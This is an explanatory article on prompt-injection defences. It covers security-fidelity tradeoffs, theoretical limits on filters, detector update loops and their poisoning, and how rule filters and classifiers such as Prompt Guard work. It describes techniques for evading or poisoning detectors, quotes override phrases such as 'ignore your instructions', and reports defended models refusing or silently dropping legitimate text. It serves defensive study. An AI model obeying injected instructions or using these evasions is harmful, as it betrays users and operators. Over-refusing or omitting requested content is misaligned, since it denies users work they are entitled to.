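Some users get refused far more often than others. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li et al. (2026) tested models trained to resist injections. When a harmless task came late in the prompt, the rejection rate rose from below 10% to as high as 90%. Adding a single token common in attack data increased false refusals by up to 50%. A person who pastes in a long document and asks a question at the end could therefore be refused much more often than the average suggests.

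### Work that a defence damages

Suppose Maria asks her assistant to translate some product reviews into Spanish, and one review contains a sentence telling the reader to ignore the other reviews and call the product terrible. A correct translation includes that sentence in Spanish. A hijacked model writes only that the product is terrible. A model trained to resist injections may leave the sentence out and translate everything else fluently. Most security tests would count this omission as a success, and Maria might never notice it.

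The example comes from *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (University of Illinois, 2026), a note accompanying a larger study, *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026). The study measured how often models omit such text. Its benchmark, SecFid, inserts a sentence called a probe into a document. The model can execute the probe as an instruction, process it as part of the document, or ignore it.

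With many ordinary test attacks, a model gives the same output whether it processes the probe as data or ignores it. For example, if the task is to list the universities in a document and the probe asks for the single word "injected", the list is the same either way. SecFid instead uses probes such as a question about which state Stanford University is in. A model that executes this probe answers "California", one that processes it as data adds Stanford to the list, and one that ignores it lists only the original universities.

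The benchmark has 1,168 examples of four tasks: extracting names, counting them, translating a text and editing one. About a third of the probes are plain questions, and the rest have typical attack phrases around them. The researchers tested 48 configurations, made up of 15 models, eight versions with added defences, and further versions with different amounts of reasoning. They defined two measures:

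- security = 1 − share of examples in which the model executed the probe
- fidelity = 1 − share of examples in which the model ignored the probe

The table gives some of the results. SecAlign retrains the model to prefer the legitimate instruction, and DefensiveTokens adds a few specially trained tokens to the start of the input.

| Configuration | Security | Fidelity | Probe processed |
|---|---|---|---|
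| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.8% | 96.5% | 57.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign | 99.3% | 71.0% | 70.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.9% | 92.3% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with SecAlign | 99.3% | 73.9% | 67.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with DefensiveTokens | 98.1% | 46.3% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5.4 without reasoning | 74.0% | 83.2% | 59.9% |
| GPT-5.4 with high reasoning | 91.4% | 83.8% | 76.9% |

Undefended Llama 3.3 70B had the highest fidelity of any configuration, and the two SecAlign models had the highest security. Hermon and colleagues conclude that no configuration achieved both. A security score can also leave out whether a model processes a probe or ignores it, and the two defences on Llama 3.1 8B differed in this respect. Of the 574 probes that hijacked the undefended model, the model processed 54% and ignored 37% with SecAlign, and processed 27% and ignored 60% with DefensiveTokens.

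However, their definition of fidelity makes undefended models look better than they are. Fidelity falls only when an output ignores the probe, so it doesn't fall when a model answers the probe and abandons the task, or when it refuses. A system that refused every task would score 100% on both measures. The last column is more informative. SecAlign increased the share of probes processed for both Llama models, even though the fidelity of each fell by more than 18 points. It made the models drop more text, but it also kept the probe from hijacking many tasks.

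**Model size** had no consistent effect on security or fidelity. Moving from the 8-billion to the 70-billion-parameter Llama raised fidelity and lowered security slightly, while moving from 14 to 32 billion parameters in Qwen did the opposite. The larger Gemma model was slightly better on both. Across Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, security rose from 69.3% to 81.8% to 85.2%, and fidelity fell from 77.3% to 68.8% to 67.7%.

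Reasoning was more useful. Low, medium and high settings raised average security by 6.3, 9.1 and 12.6 points, while fidelity fell by about a point. This improvement requires more computation and adds delay.

These averages hide large differences between tasks. With high reasoning, GPT-5.4 ignored the probe in 4.3% of translations, down from 19.1% without reasoning, and executed it in 3.6%. But in editing, the share it ignored rose from 23.1% to 46.2%. Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign ignored the probe in 46.4% of translations. Translating text that contains a command is therefore hard for some defences, but the GPT-5.4 result suggests that a model can do it well without being easy to hijack.

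Retraining can also recover some of the lost text. Hermon and colleagues retrained the smaller SecAlign model to prefer processing a probe to ignoring it, and ignoring it to executing it. They left editing out of the training and used it as a test. The retrained model ignored 16.8% of the editing probes, down from 53.5%, and still executed only around 1%. This was one experiment on one model, but it suggests that much of the damage came from training that never rewarded the model for keeping the text.

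The team also adapted 252 agent tasks in which the probe arrived in a tool's output. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 never ran the attacker's tool, but their fidelity was only 53% to 73%. The larger SecAlign model had a fidelity of 32%, compared with 44% for the same Llama model without SecAlign, so the defence accounts for only part of the loss.

All these security figures come from fixed probes, which the researchers wrote before seeing any model's response. An adaptive attacker could probably do better than these probes against the models that scored 99.3%. Nobody has yet measured how such attacks would affect fidelity.

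### Weighing a hijack against a dropped passage

Hermon and colleagues argue that no single setting is right for every system, because the harm from each kind of mistake differs. Suppose a system must either keep a suspicious passage or drop it, and the probability that the passage is an attack is *α*. Let *C*<sub>sec</sub> be the cost of a hijack and *C*<sub>fid</sub> the cost of dropping a legitimate passage. Keeping the passage has an expected cost of *α* × *C*<sub>sec</sub>, and dropping it has an expected cost of (1 − *α*) × *C*<sub>fid</sub>. Dropping is cheaper when:

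*α* > *C*<sub>fid</sub> ÷ (*C*<sub>fid</sub> + *C*<sub>sec</sub>)

If a missing sentence costs a translation service $9 and a hijacked translation costs it $1, the service should drop a sentence only when the probability that it is an attack is above 90%. For a payment agent that loses $1 from a missing sentence and $999 from a hijack, the threshold is 0.1%. The translation service should therefore keep a sentence with a 5% chance of being an attack, while the payment agent should drop it.

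The argument is sound, but it needs a reliable value of *α*. Biswas found that detectors gave many real attacks scores below 1%, so an operator can't simply use a detector's score as the probability.

Real systems also have more than two options. They can ask the user, send the passage to a human reviewer, or keep the text but remove the model's power to act on it. Hermon and colleagues acknowledge these options but note that each has drawbacks, such as delay and extra work for the user. Removing the power to act seems especially suitable for translation, since a translator rarely needs to send email. A hijack could then spoil the translation but do little else.

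### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Operators usually want a filter that uses much less compute than the model it protects. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that such a filter can't be reliable for every possible model. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model, and a way of generating malicious prompts for it, for which no filter much faster than the model can tell the malicious prompts from the innocent ones.

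The proof assumes that there are time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a long time to solve. In the standard example, the solver starts with a number and squares it *t* times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by *n*, the product of two secret primes. The creator knows the primes and can use them to take a shortcut. Cryptographers believe, but have not proved, that everyone else must do the squarings one after another, which would mean that extra processors don't help.

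The attacker in the proof encrypts a harmful request, using the puzzle's solution as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits. A language model normally uses random bits to choose among likely next tokens, and the attacker instead uses these bits to generate an innocent-looking prompt. The target model, a model built for the proof, recovers the bits from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and obeys it. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can't tell the bits from random ones, so if it blocks these prompts it must also block innocent ones.

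The published version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), also assumes one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse and help make the puzzle look random. The 2025 version has two further theorems that need no time-lock puzzles. They apply even to filters slower than the model, as long as the filters' running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Both require the model to cooperate with the attacker. One assumes one-way functions and a secret key shared by the model and the attacker, and the other assumes public-key encryption and a model with its own public key.

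The result has limited bearing on the filters companies use today. In *Lecture 18*, their notes on a talk Gluch gave at MIT, Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) explain that the theorem builds a malicious model around an ordinary one. It doesn't show that any particular deployed model has undetectable malicious prompts. There is no reason to expect an honestly trained chatbot to search its prompts for hidden puzzles.

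The theorem also requires the filter to be much faster than the model. If the model takes *t* steps, the theorem covers filters that take fewer than about *t*<sup>*ε*</sup> steps, where *ε* is some constant between 0 and 1. If *ε* were one half and the model took a trillion steps, filters that took fewer than about a million would fail. Real filters may use only tens or hundreds of times less computation than the models they guard, and the theorem doesn't give a safe ratio or predict how many ordinary attacks a filter will miss.

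To connect the theorem to practice, Ball and colleagues ran 1,097 jailbreak prompts through two small released filters. Llama Guard 2 missed 34% of the prompts and ShieldGemma missed 79%. When the researchers encoded the prompts in various simple ways, Llama Guard 2 missed 66% to 88% and ShieldGemma missed 78% to 92%. But such encodings take very little computation to undo, so a small filter with a decoding step could presumably catch many of these prompts. The experiments are therefore better evidence of gaps in the filters' training than of a computational limit.

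Ball and colleagues conclude that developers must spend at least as much on safety as on capability. That conclusion goes well beyond the theorem, which concerns the worst case for filters outside the model. The theorem does show that running many weak filters in parallel wouldn't help in that case, because none of them could solve the puzzle in time.

The theorem on input filters doesn't cover activation probes, which read states the protected model has already computed, or limits on tools, which work without recognising the malicious prompt. Ball and colleagues prove a separate result about output filters, but it concerns harm that neither the model nor the filter can measure directly. It is much easier to check whether Maria's assistant is about to send an email.

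## How a defence is updated when attacks change

An attack that would be profitable across thousands of mailboxes can lose the attacker money if the operator blocks it early. How soon the operator can block it depends largely on how easy the defence is to update.

### Five parts of updatability

Updatability has five parts that an operator can measure. The table gives figures from *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) for SESG, an automated system that updates a commercial detector. Some of the researchers work for Sangfor, the Chinese security company that sells the detector.

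| Part | Figure for Sangfor's detector |
|---|---|
| Time from discovery to fix | 16 to 24 hours, against 40 to 90 hours by hand |
| Examples needed | At least 30, which language models expand to about 4,000 |
| Computation needed | About 6 hours of training on eight H100 processors, and sometimes a further stage of about 8 hours |
| Risk of breaking what worked | The F1 score on any earlier threat may fall by at most 5 points |
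| Who can make the change | Sangfor's security staff, with about 2 hours of work |

The time in the first row is measured from when staff begin to confirm an attack, so it leaves out any time the attack was working unnoticed. It also seems to leave out the final review before release. Even so, the improvement is large. Sangfor's staff used to handle three or four new threats a month. Between April and June 2026, SESG dealt with 14 out of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language for which the models wrote poor training data, and staff took it over after two failed rounds.

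A defence that generalises well needs fewer updates, because it already catches attacks its developers have never seen. Detectors often generalise poorly. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave 100 harmful requests to Meta's Llama Guard, which blocked 72% of them. When they disguised the same requests in three ways absent from its training, it blocked 50%, 20% and 12%.

Moving a detector's threshold takes effect at once and needs no examples, but it differs from an update because it adds no information about the new attack and only exchanges misses for false alarms. Biswas's tests showed that this helps much only if the detector's scores already separate the attacks from benign text.

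### Kinds of change, from least to most effort

Suppose pupils discover that the homework assistant will write a finished essay if they ask for it as a speech in a play. The quickest fix is a rule that blocks requests containing both "essay" and "play". *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes such rules as fast and precise on known wording but easy to evade with a paraphrase. For example, a pupil could ask for a monologue instead. The developer could also store the pupils' request as an example and have the detector compare new requests with it, which should catch some paraphrases too.

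Updating a judge that uses a written policy takes slightly more thought. The developer can add a sentence saying that an essay inside a work of fiction still counts as an essay. This requires no training, but the developer should check that the judge still allows pupils' requests for help with drama homework.

Software can make these small changes too. In Liang, Xu and colleagues' *CAITLYN* (2026), a language model reads an attack that got through and writes a new rule or judge prompt. A separate program tests the candidate on sets of attacks and benign inputs, and sends it back for revision if it fails on either. The system started with 24 rules and prompts, and with the additions, new kinds of attack succeeded substantially less often against three agents.

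Retraining a small classifier takes hundreds or thousands of examples and some hours of computing, and only someone with access to its parameters can do it. Retraining the protected model costs more and can alter everything else the model does. A company that rents a closed model has to wait for the developer to retrain it.

The largest change is to redesign the system. The school's developer could build an assistant that only comments on text a pupil has already written. That would stop many future jailbreaks as well as this one, but pupils would lose other kinds of help. The order from smallest to largest change is only rough, since a redesign such as removing one tool from an agent may take a single line of code.

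### Rapid Response

In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng, Michael and colleagues proposed that developers rely less on building an unbeatable detector and more on noticing new jailbreaks and blocking them quickly. They tested this on six jailbreak strategies. For each strategy, the defender saw as few as one successful example, and a language model wrote up to 1,000 variants of it with different harmful aims.

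The team compared five ways of using these variants:

- writing text-matching rules;
- training a simple classifier on numerical summaries of the prompts;
- showing the detector the five most similar examples;
- retraining the detector;
- adding a protective instruction to the user's prompt.

Retraining the detector worked best. With one example per strategy, it cut attack success more than 240-fold on new attacks of the same kinds, and more than 15-fold on altered versions that the defender had not seen. Text-matching rules did nearly as well against the original strategies but considerably worse against the altered ones, so the extra effort of retraining was worthwhile mainly when the attack changed.

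Adding variants greatly reduced the share of attacks that succeeded. When the team retrained the detector on the observed examples alone, about 12% of attacks succeeded, counting both original and altered strategies. With 1,000 variants per strategy, about 1.3% did. The team also reset the retrained detector's threshold to keep refusals of ordinary requests at their previous level, so the gain didn't come from flagging more requests overall.

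However, the researchers chose the altered attacks in advance, so the test didn't include an attacker who studies the updated detector and tries again. Peng and colleagues also say that for the approach to work in practice, someone has to notice the jailbreak soon and a single failure must do little harm. The homework assistant meets the second condition, but an agent that can empty a bank account doesn't.

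*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic adopted Rapid Response in its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards, a set of protections for its more capable models. OpenAI also uses the phrase "rapid response" for the process that protects its browser agent.

### The update loop in HASTE

Most automated updating follows a similar loop: collect attacks, label them, generate variants, retrain, test for regressions (things the previous version did better) and release. *Proactive Hardening of LLM Defenses with HASTE* (Chen, Aranda and colleagues, 2026) describes one such loop in detail. The researchers, who work at the security company Palo Alto Networks, applied it to ProtectAI's detector.

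1. **Collect.** The team gathered about 4,500 malicious prompts from public datasets, real attacks, internal findings and hacking contests. They set 1,000 aside for testing.
2. **Label.** They sorted the prompts by technique, such as role play or disguised spelling, so that they could later see which techniques the detector missed.
3. **Generate variants.** GPT-4o combined five prompts at a time into a new one. In some versions of the experiment, software then paraphrased the result, altered its spacing and capitals, or put it into another format. The detector examined the new prompts, and the ones it missed could become starting material for the next round. Researchers call these misses hard negatives.
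4. **Retrain.** After five rounds and again after ten, the team retrained the detector on the accumulated attacks and an equal number of benign prompts.
5. **Test for regressions.** They ran each retrained detector on test data that had played no part in the loop.

The labels in such a loop aren't always reliable. GPT-4o answered the new prompts and another model scored the answers for harm from 1 to 10, to check that the prompts were real attacks. In the first round, 65% of the answers scored 1, the lowest score. The paper describes the cut-off in two different ways, so it is unclear how many harmless prompts were used in training as attacks.

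Searching for hard negatives was a very effective attack. When the team started each round only from missed prompts and paraphrased the results, the original detector's accuracy on the generated test data fell from 95.9% to 37.0% after one round and to 31.8% after ten.

The benefit for defence was less clear. Retraining on those prompts raised accuracy on the separate test data from 82.1% to 94.2% after ten rounds, but retraining on paraphrases of ordinary starting prompts, without any search for hard negatives, raised it to 94.1%. Chen and colleagues suggest that their test was too easy to reveal the difference. That is possible, but the experiment measured attacks only against the original detector, so it doesn't show how well the retrained one would detect prompts found by a new search.

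The regression tests were more informative than the overall scores. The simplest version of the loop, without paraphrasing or hard negatives, made the detector about a point worse after five rounds, although it improved by the tenth. Another version, which mixed missed prompts with original ones, improved the detector mostly by reducing false alarms. After five rounds, accuracy on benign prompts had risen from 70.4% to 90.3%, while accuracy on the different kinds of attack had risen by 0.4 to 6.2 points.

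On test prompts that the team had also paraphrased and reformatted, the same version improved by 62.7 points on benign text but lost between 4.1 and 10.2 points on every kind of attack. An operator who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed these losses and released the version. The version still flagged nearly 10% of benign prompts, which would mean about 100 false alarms per attack if one prompt in 1,000 were malicious.

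The last step is release, which requires a rule for rejecting bad updates. SESG releases a new detector only if its F1 is at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and has not fallen by more than 5 points on any earlier one. If the new score is below 90, the system generates new training data, and results in between lead to another stage of training. SecWest's *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal*, the abstract of a 2026 conference talk, describes a rule based on recall and a maximum false positive rate. This rule seems better, because F1 can hide a rise in false alarms when the test set contains many attacks.

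### How AI companies run their loops

OpenAI and Google try to find attacks on their own systems before outsiders do. For its browser agent, OpenAI trained a language model as an attacker, rewarding it for successful injections. The attacker proposes an injection, a simulator runs the agent on it, and the attacker uses the agent's reasoning and actions to revise the injection. Outsiders can't see that reasoning, which should help OpenAI find attacks sooner than they can.

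OpenAI trains the agent on successful attacks and also uses them to improve its monitoring, the safety instructions in the agent's prompt and the surrounding software. When it observes real attackers using a technique, it can imitate them in the same loop. OpenAI gives no figures for how long a fix takes, what it costs or how much it lowers attack success, so outsiders can't compare its loop with Sangfor's on the five parts of updatability.

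Google keeps a catalogue of attacks on its Workspace assistant, drawn from human and automated testing and outside reports. According to a summary by daily.dev, the company uses new attacks to generate synthetic training data, then updates its fixed rules, its classifiers, the prompts it gives to models and the Gemini model itself. An operator with access to all of these can add a rule quickly while the slower retraining continues.

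Google DeepMind (2025) said that searching for weaknesses by hand was too slow. SecurityWeek reports that adaptive attacks raised the success rate against Gemini 2.0's defences in 16 of 24 cases. Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 on injections from its automated attacker, and it still repeats this process.

### When more attacks don't make a better defence

Automated attack tools can produce thousands of successful injections, but having more of them doesn't guarantee a stronger defence. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran two published attack tools against a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

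The team used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each collection, rewarding it for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. They then tested both copies on 40 pairs of user and attacker tasks from AgentDojo, using three attacks that were absent from the training, and recorded the highest of the three success rates. They also repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B and with a second method, which trains the model to copy what it did when there was no injection.

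| Model and training method | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 47.5% (19 of 40) | 27.5% (11 of 40) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% (11 of 40) | 25.0% (10 of 40) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, copying | 20.0% (8 of 40) | 15.0% (6 of 40) |
| Qwen3-4B, copying | 12.5% (5 of 40) | 15.0% (6 of 40) |

PISmith's larger collection produced the more vulnerable model in three of the four setups. But the sample is small, and outside the first row the differences are only one or two tasks. For Llama, the two collections were also almost the same size (1,783 and 1,671). Even the gap between 19 and 11 would arise by chance roughly one time in 15 if the two copies were equally vulnerable and the results independent. Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the team also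 chose tasks on which simple attacks had already beaten the unprotected Qwen model, so the rates are probably higher than they would be on typical tasks.

Two-thirds more injections brought no consistent benefit, which suggests that more attacks don't necessarily make a defence stronger. The study is only weak evidence that they make it worse.

He et al. think the larger collection mostly contained rewordings of a few techniques. Once an attack tool finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it can earn rewards by repeating the trick in new words. Both tools have features that encourage variety, but these are based on wording. RL-Hammer could satisfy its variety feature by changing capitalisation or adding irrelevant text.

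To test this explanation, the researchers used a language model to extract the techniques from each collection as it grew, then scored from 0 to 1 how well those techniques accounted for a set of unseen injections. On Qwen, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2, and PISmith's stopped rising after the first fifth of its training. The team's own attack tool, which earns an extra reward for a technique it hasn't used before, reached about 0.6. These results fit the explanation, but the team calls it only the likely cause.

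Models the team trained with its full method resisted attacks better. Attackers who rewrote their injections about 250 times per task succeeded on at most 10% of the same 40 pairs. For teams that repeatedly update a defence, the number of distinct attack techniques in the training data is probably a better measure of progress than the number of attacks.

### Forgetting

An update that stops a new attack can also make a model worse at ordinary tasks. In the *PIPETTE* experiments, the standard training methods reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Qwen completed from 61.9% to between 49.5% and 60.8%. For Llama, the share fell from 40.2% to between 15.5% and 29.9%.

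A detector can also lose its ability to catch old attacks through catastrophic forgetting, a collapse in a neural network's performance on earlier tasks after training on new data. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026), a study of attacks on computer networks, describes three kinds of remedy. Developers can penalise changes to the parameters that earlier tasks depend on, mix old examples into the new training data, or add new parameters for each task. Protecting old knowledge too much makes it hard for the detector to learn anything new.

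Sangfor's system trains each new version from the same starting model on data from every round so far, so a bad update does not carry over to later versions. After six rounds, none of its F1 scores on six general safety tests had fallen by more than 0.3 points. The drawback is that the training set keeps growing, which SESG limits by discarding 30% to 50% of each new batch, mostly examples that the detector already handles well.

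AdaptiveGuard changes only a small part of a detector when it meets an unfamiliar jailbreak. Yang and colleagues found that it needed a median of two update steps per attack and kept an F1 of about 85% on its original kind of data. But it updates only when a prompt looks unusual. Ming and colleagues tested it on misinformation about territorial disputes, which reads like ordinary text. It never updated, and its F1 was 18.8%.

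### Poisoned updates

Update loops learn from text that attackers write, so attackers can influence the next version of the defence. Huang and colleagues tested this on a reconstruction of Rapid Response. Their attacker submitted working jailbreaks that also contained prompt injections aimed at the model that writes the variants. The loop then produced misleading training examples and labelled them as attacks.

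The attacker could poison 1% of a 6,000-example training set with just 18 submissions, because the loop turns each submitted jailbreak into several training examples. At that level, the retrained detector flagged up to 100% of harmless prompts of a type the attacker chose, such as multiple-choice questions. In other experiments, it missed up to 96% of jailbreaks that contained the attacker's chosen feature, even when they used strategies the detector had trained on.

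The researchers ran these attacks on an open detector, Llama Guard 4, and not on any company's live system, which may have further checks. Sangfor has a person confirm each new threat, partly to make poisoning harder, but a poisoned submission could pass that review because it is a real jailbreak. Checking the generated variants before training seems more promising, because the misleading examples appear there. Testing the new detector on many kinds of harmless text should also help, though a narrow target, such as prompts that mention one company, would be easy to miss.

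## Text filters, trained classifiers and model judges

How a detector classifies text largely determines how often an operator has to update it and how much work each update takes. A keyword rule, a small classifier and a language model acting as a judge could each check the planted email that tells Maria's assistant to write a resignation letter. Each would use different evidence and miss some versions of the email that another would catch.

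### Rules and other simple filters

A pattern rule matches specific wording, such as "ignore" shortly before "instructions". It flags the planted email if the email begins by telling the assistant to ignore its instructions, but misses it if the email only asks for a resignation letter. A rule against the word "resignation" would block real correspondence.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* tests prompt-shield, an open-source package with 26 rule-based detectors. The detectors caught 978 of 1,000 attacks from the *LLMail-Inject* contest, but only one of 60 in a collection from the company deepset. The contest attacks mostly contained explicit commands to override the assistant, while the deepset attacks were mostly paraphrases. On three other collections, the rules caught on average about 92% of explicit overrides, 99% of attempts to extract private data and 37% of subtler injections, so a rule filter's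 overall recall depends heavily on the mix of attacks in the test set.

The false positive rate also varied. The rules flagged 3 of 339 harmless texts written to contain attack vocabulary (0.9%), but 56 of 176 harmless requests in AgentHarm, a test of AI agents (32%). Many AgentHarm requests use the language of system administration.

Other filters look for improbable text. A small language model can calculate the probability of each token given the tokens before it, and perplexity summarises these probabilities for a text of *n* tokens:

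perplexity = (*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>n</sub>)<sup>−1/n</sup>

If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. Some automated attacks produce strings of near-nonsense with very high perplexity, which a perplexity test catches easily. A request for a resignation letter in ordinary English does not stand out, and in a long email a short strange passage can have little effect on the average. *Beyond Pattern Matching* proposes measuring how perplexity changes through a document instead, but prompt-shield did not yet include this method in July 2026.

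Prompt-shield includes a test for sudden changes of style, on the theory that an injected document has two authors. It compares overlapping windows of 50 tokens on nine features, such as sentence length and the share of capital letters. The test and the rules together scored a perfect F1 on documents that the developer had built with the detector in mind. But the style test alone caught none of the 30 injections in a set of 50 new documents, where the injections matched the style of the surrounding text.

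A filter can also compare the email with stored attacks. Many do this with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that tend to be similar for texts with similar meanings. Prompt-shield uses Smith–Waterman alignment, a method that biologists use to find related stretches of protein or DNA despite mutations. It lines up the email's words with each of 187 stored attack phrases. An identical word adds 3 points, a word from the same group of synonyms adds 2, and a mismatch or gap subtracts 1. An exact copy of a four-word phrase would score 12. A paraphrase that replaced all four words with listed synonyms would score 8, or 0.67 of the maximum, which is above the threshold of 0.6.

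Adding alignment to the rules raised the number of deepset attacks caught from 1 to 14, with no false alarms on that collection's 56 benign texts. But false alarms on the 339 texts with attack vocabulary rose from 3 to 13. The developer then rewrote 20 attacks using synonyms that were not on the list, and alignment caught none of them, down from 19. An attacker could do the same, since the list is public.

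An attacker searching for a way past a filter tends to produce many texts that score just below its threshold. Prompt-shield can count these near misses for each sender and temporarily lower that sender's threshold. In a test with a threshold of 0.7, it let through ten messages scoring 0.65, then blocked an eleventh scoring 0.63. This confirms only that the feature works as designed. An attacker with many email addresses could avoid it.

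A filter can delete the suspicious passage from an email rather than reject the whole message, so Maria's assistant still gets the dates it needs. This works only if the filter finds the entire injection. A rule that deleted the words "ignore your instructions" would leave the request for a resignation letter intact. *CausalArmor* estimates how strongly each passage influences the agent's next action and cleans the most influential one, which takes more computation than a rule. Any deletion can also remove text the user wanted.

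### How a small classifier reaches a verdict

Meta's Prompt Guard 2 comes in two sizes, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. Both are encoders, which are language models that process text but don't generate it. An encoder converts each token into a list of numbers that depend on the words before and after it. A final layer turns these numbers into one score for "benign" and one for "malicious", and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities.

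Developers start with an encoder already trained on general text, then train it on labelled examples, adjusting its parameters to reduce the cross-entropy loss. This loss is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. A *p* of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, while a *p* of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6, so confident mistakes have the largest effect on training.

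According to Meta's model card, the training data combined public collections of benign and malicious text with synthetic injections and attacks on earlier versions. Meta also added a second penalty based on energy. If the two raw scores are *a* and *b*, the usual definition is:

energy = −ln(*e*<sup>*a*</sup> + *e*<sup>*b*</sup>)

Large raw scores make the energy strongly negative. Penalising this on benign prompts makes the classifier less likely to assign extreme confidence to the benign texts in its training set, which should help it classify unfamiliar ones. On Meta's private jailbreak test, recall at a 1% false positive rate was 21.2% for the first Prompt Guard and 97.5% for the new 86-million-parameter model. AUC rose only from 0.987 to 0.998, so it reflects little of the improvement.

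The smaller model had a recall of 88.7% and took 19 milliseconds per classification, while the larger one took 92 milliseconds on the same processor. The smaller model is also weaker in languages other than English. Meta's *Prompt Guard* page suggests it for developers who have limited computing resources and need only English.

If an email is longer than the classifier's 512-token limit, the application scores it in pieces and compares the highest score with the threshold. Each extra piece adds another chance of a false alarm. If the false positive rate is 1% per piece and errors are independent, a harmless ten-piece document has a nearly 10% chance of being flagged (1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>). An operator who checks long attachments should therefore measure false positives per document.

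The operator also has to choose the threshold. Suppose the company behind Maria's assistant collects 5,000 ordinary emails and will accept a false positive rate of 1%. It scores them all and sets the threshold so that only 50 score above it. Thresholds don't transfer well between detectors. *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M GEOInjection*, a retrained version of Meta's model, comes with a threshold of 0.9808, chosen to keep false positives at or below 2%. Biswas's thresholds for the released detectors, set for a 1% false positive rate, were all below 0.03.

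The most important limitation is Meta's definition of "malicious". The classifier should flag a text only if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not the attack is harmful or likely to work. The first Prompt Guard had a separate label for text that might make a model follow unintended instructions, but Meta dropped it after finding that objective too broad to be useful. If the planted email asks for a resignation letter without explicitly trying to override earlier instructions, the new classifier would be correct under this definition to let it through. The narrow definition probably explains many of the misses in Biswas's test of instructions inside documents.

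Outside tests gave similar results. Mozilla.ai reports on its *Prompt Guard* page that the classifier has a recall of 97% on attacks from Gandalf, a game in which players try to get a chatbot to reveal a password, but an F1 of 0.235 on the deepset collection. If Mozilla.ai used the same 60 attacks as *Beyond Pattern Matching*, a detector would get that F1 by catching eight of them with no false alarms.

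### What JavelinGuard found about architecture

*JavelinGuard* (Datta and Rajasekar, 2025) tested whether a more elaborate design makes a better classifier by training five designs on about 120,000 texts. The versions in the table all use ModernBERT-large, an encoder with 395 million parameters that accepts up to 8,192 tokens.

| Design | From the encoder's output to a verdict | Accuracy on JavelinBench | Accuracy on BIPIA | Attacks missed in ToxicChat |
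|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharanga | Averages the tokens' numbers and applies one simple layer | 88.9% | 88.0% | 25.0% |
| Mahendra | Gives some tokens more weight and applies several layers | 94.5% | 84.8% | 2.0% |
| Vaishnava | Passes a summary of the text to a random forest, a large group of decision trees | 88.2% | 80.8% | 47.5% |
| Ashwina | Passes the summary to decision trees that correct one another's errors | 90.2% | 79.2% | 46.6% |
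| Raudra | Works like Mahendra, with separate weights and layers for jailbreaks and injections | 96.2% | 82.4% | 3.4% |

JavelinBench is the researchers' own collection of difficult cases, BIPIA contains indirect injections, and ToxicChat contains ordinary chat with a few jailbreaks.

Mahendra and Raudra also use focal loss, which multiplies the usual penalty by (1 − *p*)<sup>*γ*</sup>, where *p* is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. With *γ* = 2, the penalty falls to a hundredth of its usual size when *p* is 0.9, and to a quarter when *p* is 0.5. Training therefore concentrates on the examples that the classifier still gets wrong. This may have helped on ToxicChat, where only 2% of the texts were attacks, but the experiment changed several features at once, so it can't show which of them mattered.

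The more complex designs did not always do better. The simplest did best on BIPIA, although it beat Raudra by only seven of the test's 125 texts. The choice of encoder made a larger difference on that test. When Datta and Rajasekar built Raudra on NeoBERT, it missed 59.7% of the BIPIA attacks, compared with 13.4% on ModernBERT.

The comparisons with outside detectors are less reliable. Datta and Rajasekar sell security software, they built JavelinBench, and their training data came partly from the same sources as some of the tests. They also tested GPT-4o as a judge with only a short, untuned prompt. GPT-4o and the larger Prompt Guard 2 both had their highest miss rates on BIPIA, at 89.6% and 98.5%, compared with 30.0% and 46.7% on JavelinBench.

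The pattern reversed on ImprovedLLM, a jailbreak collection. Both detectors caught more than 90% of the attacks but flagged over half of the prompts labelled benign, while Raudra flagged 0.9%. The two detectors are built very differently, so their frequent disagreement with the labels may simply mean that the collection uses a narrower definition of an attack than they do. A classifier trained on similar labels would have an advantage on this collection, but that would be weak evidence of how it would treat Maria's mail.

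### Harmless text that sounds like an attack

Some classifiers would flag a harmless email such as "Please ignore my previous message, the meeting is on Tuesday" because words like "ignore" are common in the attacks they were trained on. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) introduces a test, NotInject, to measure this kind of error.

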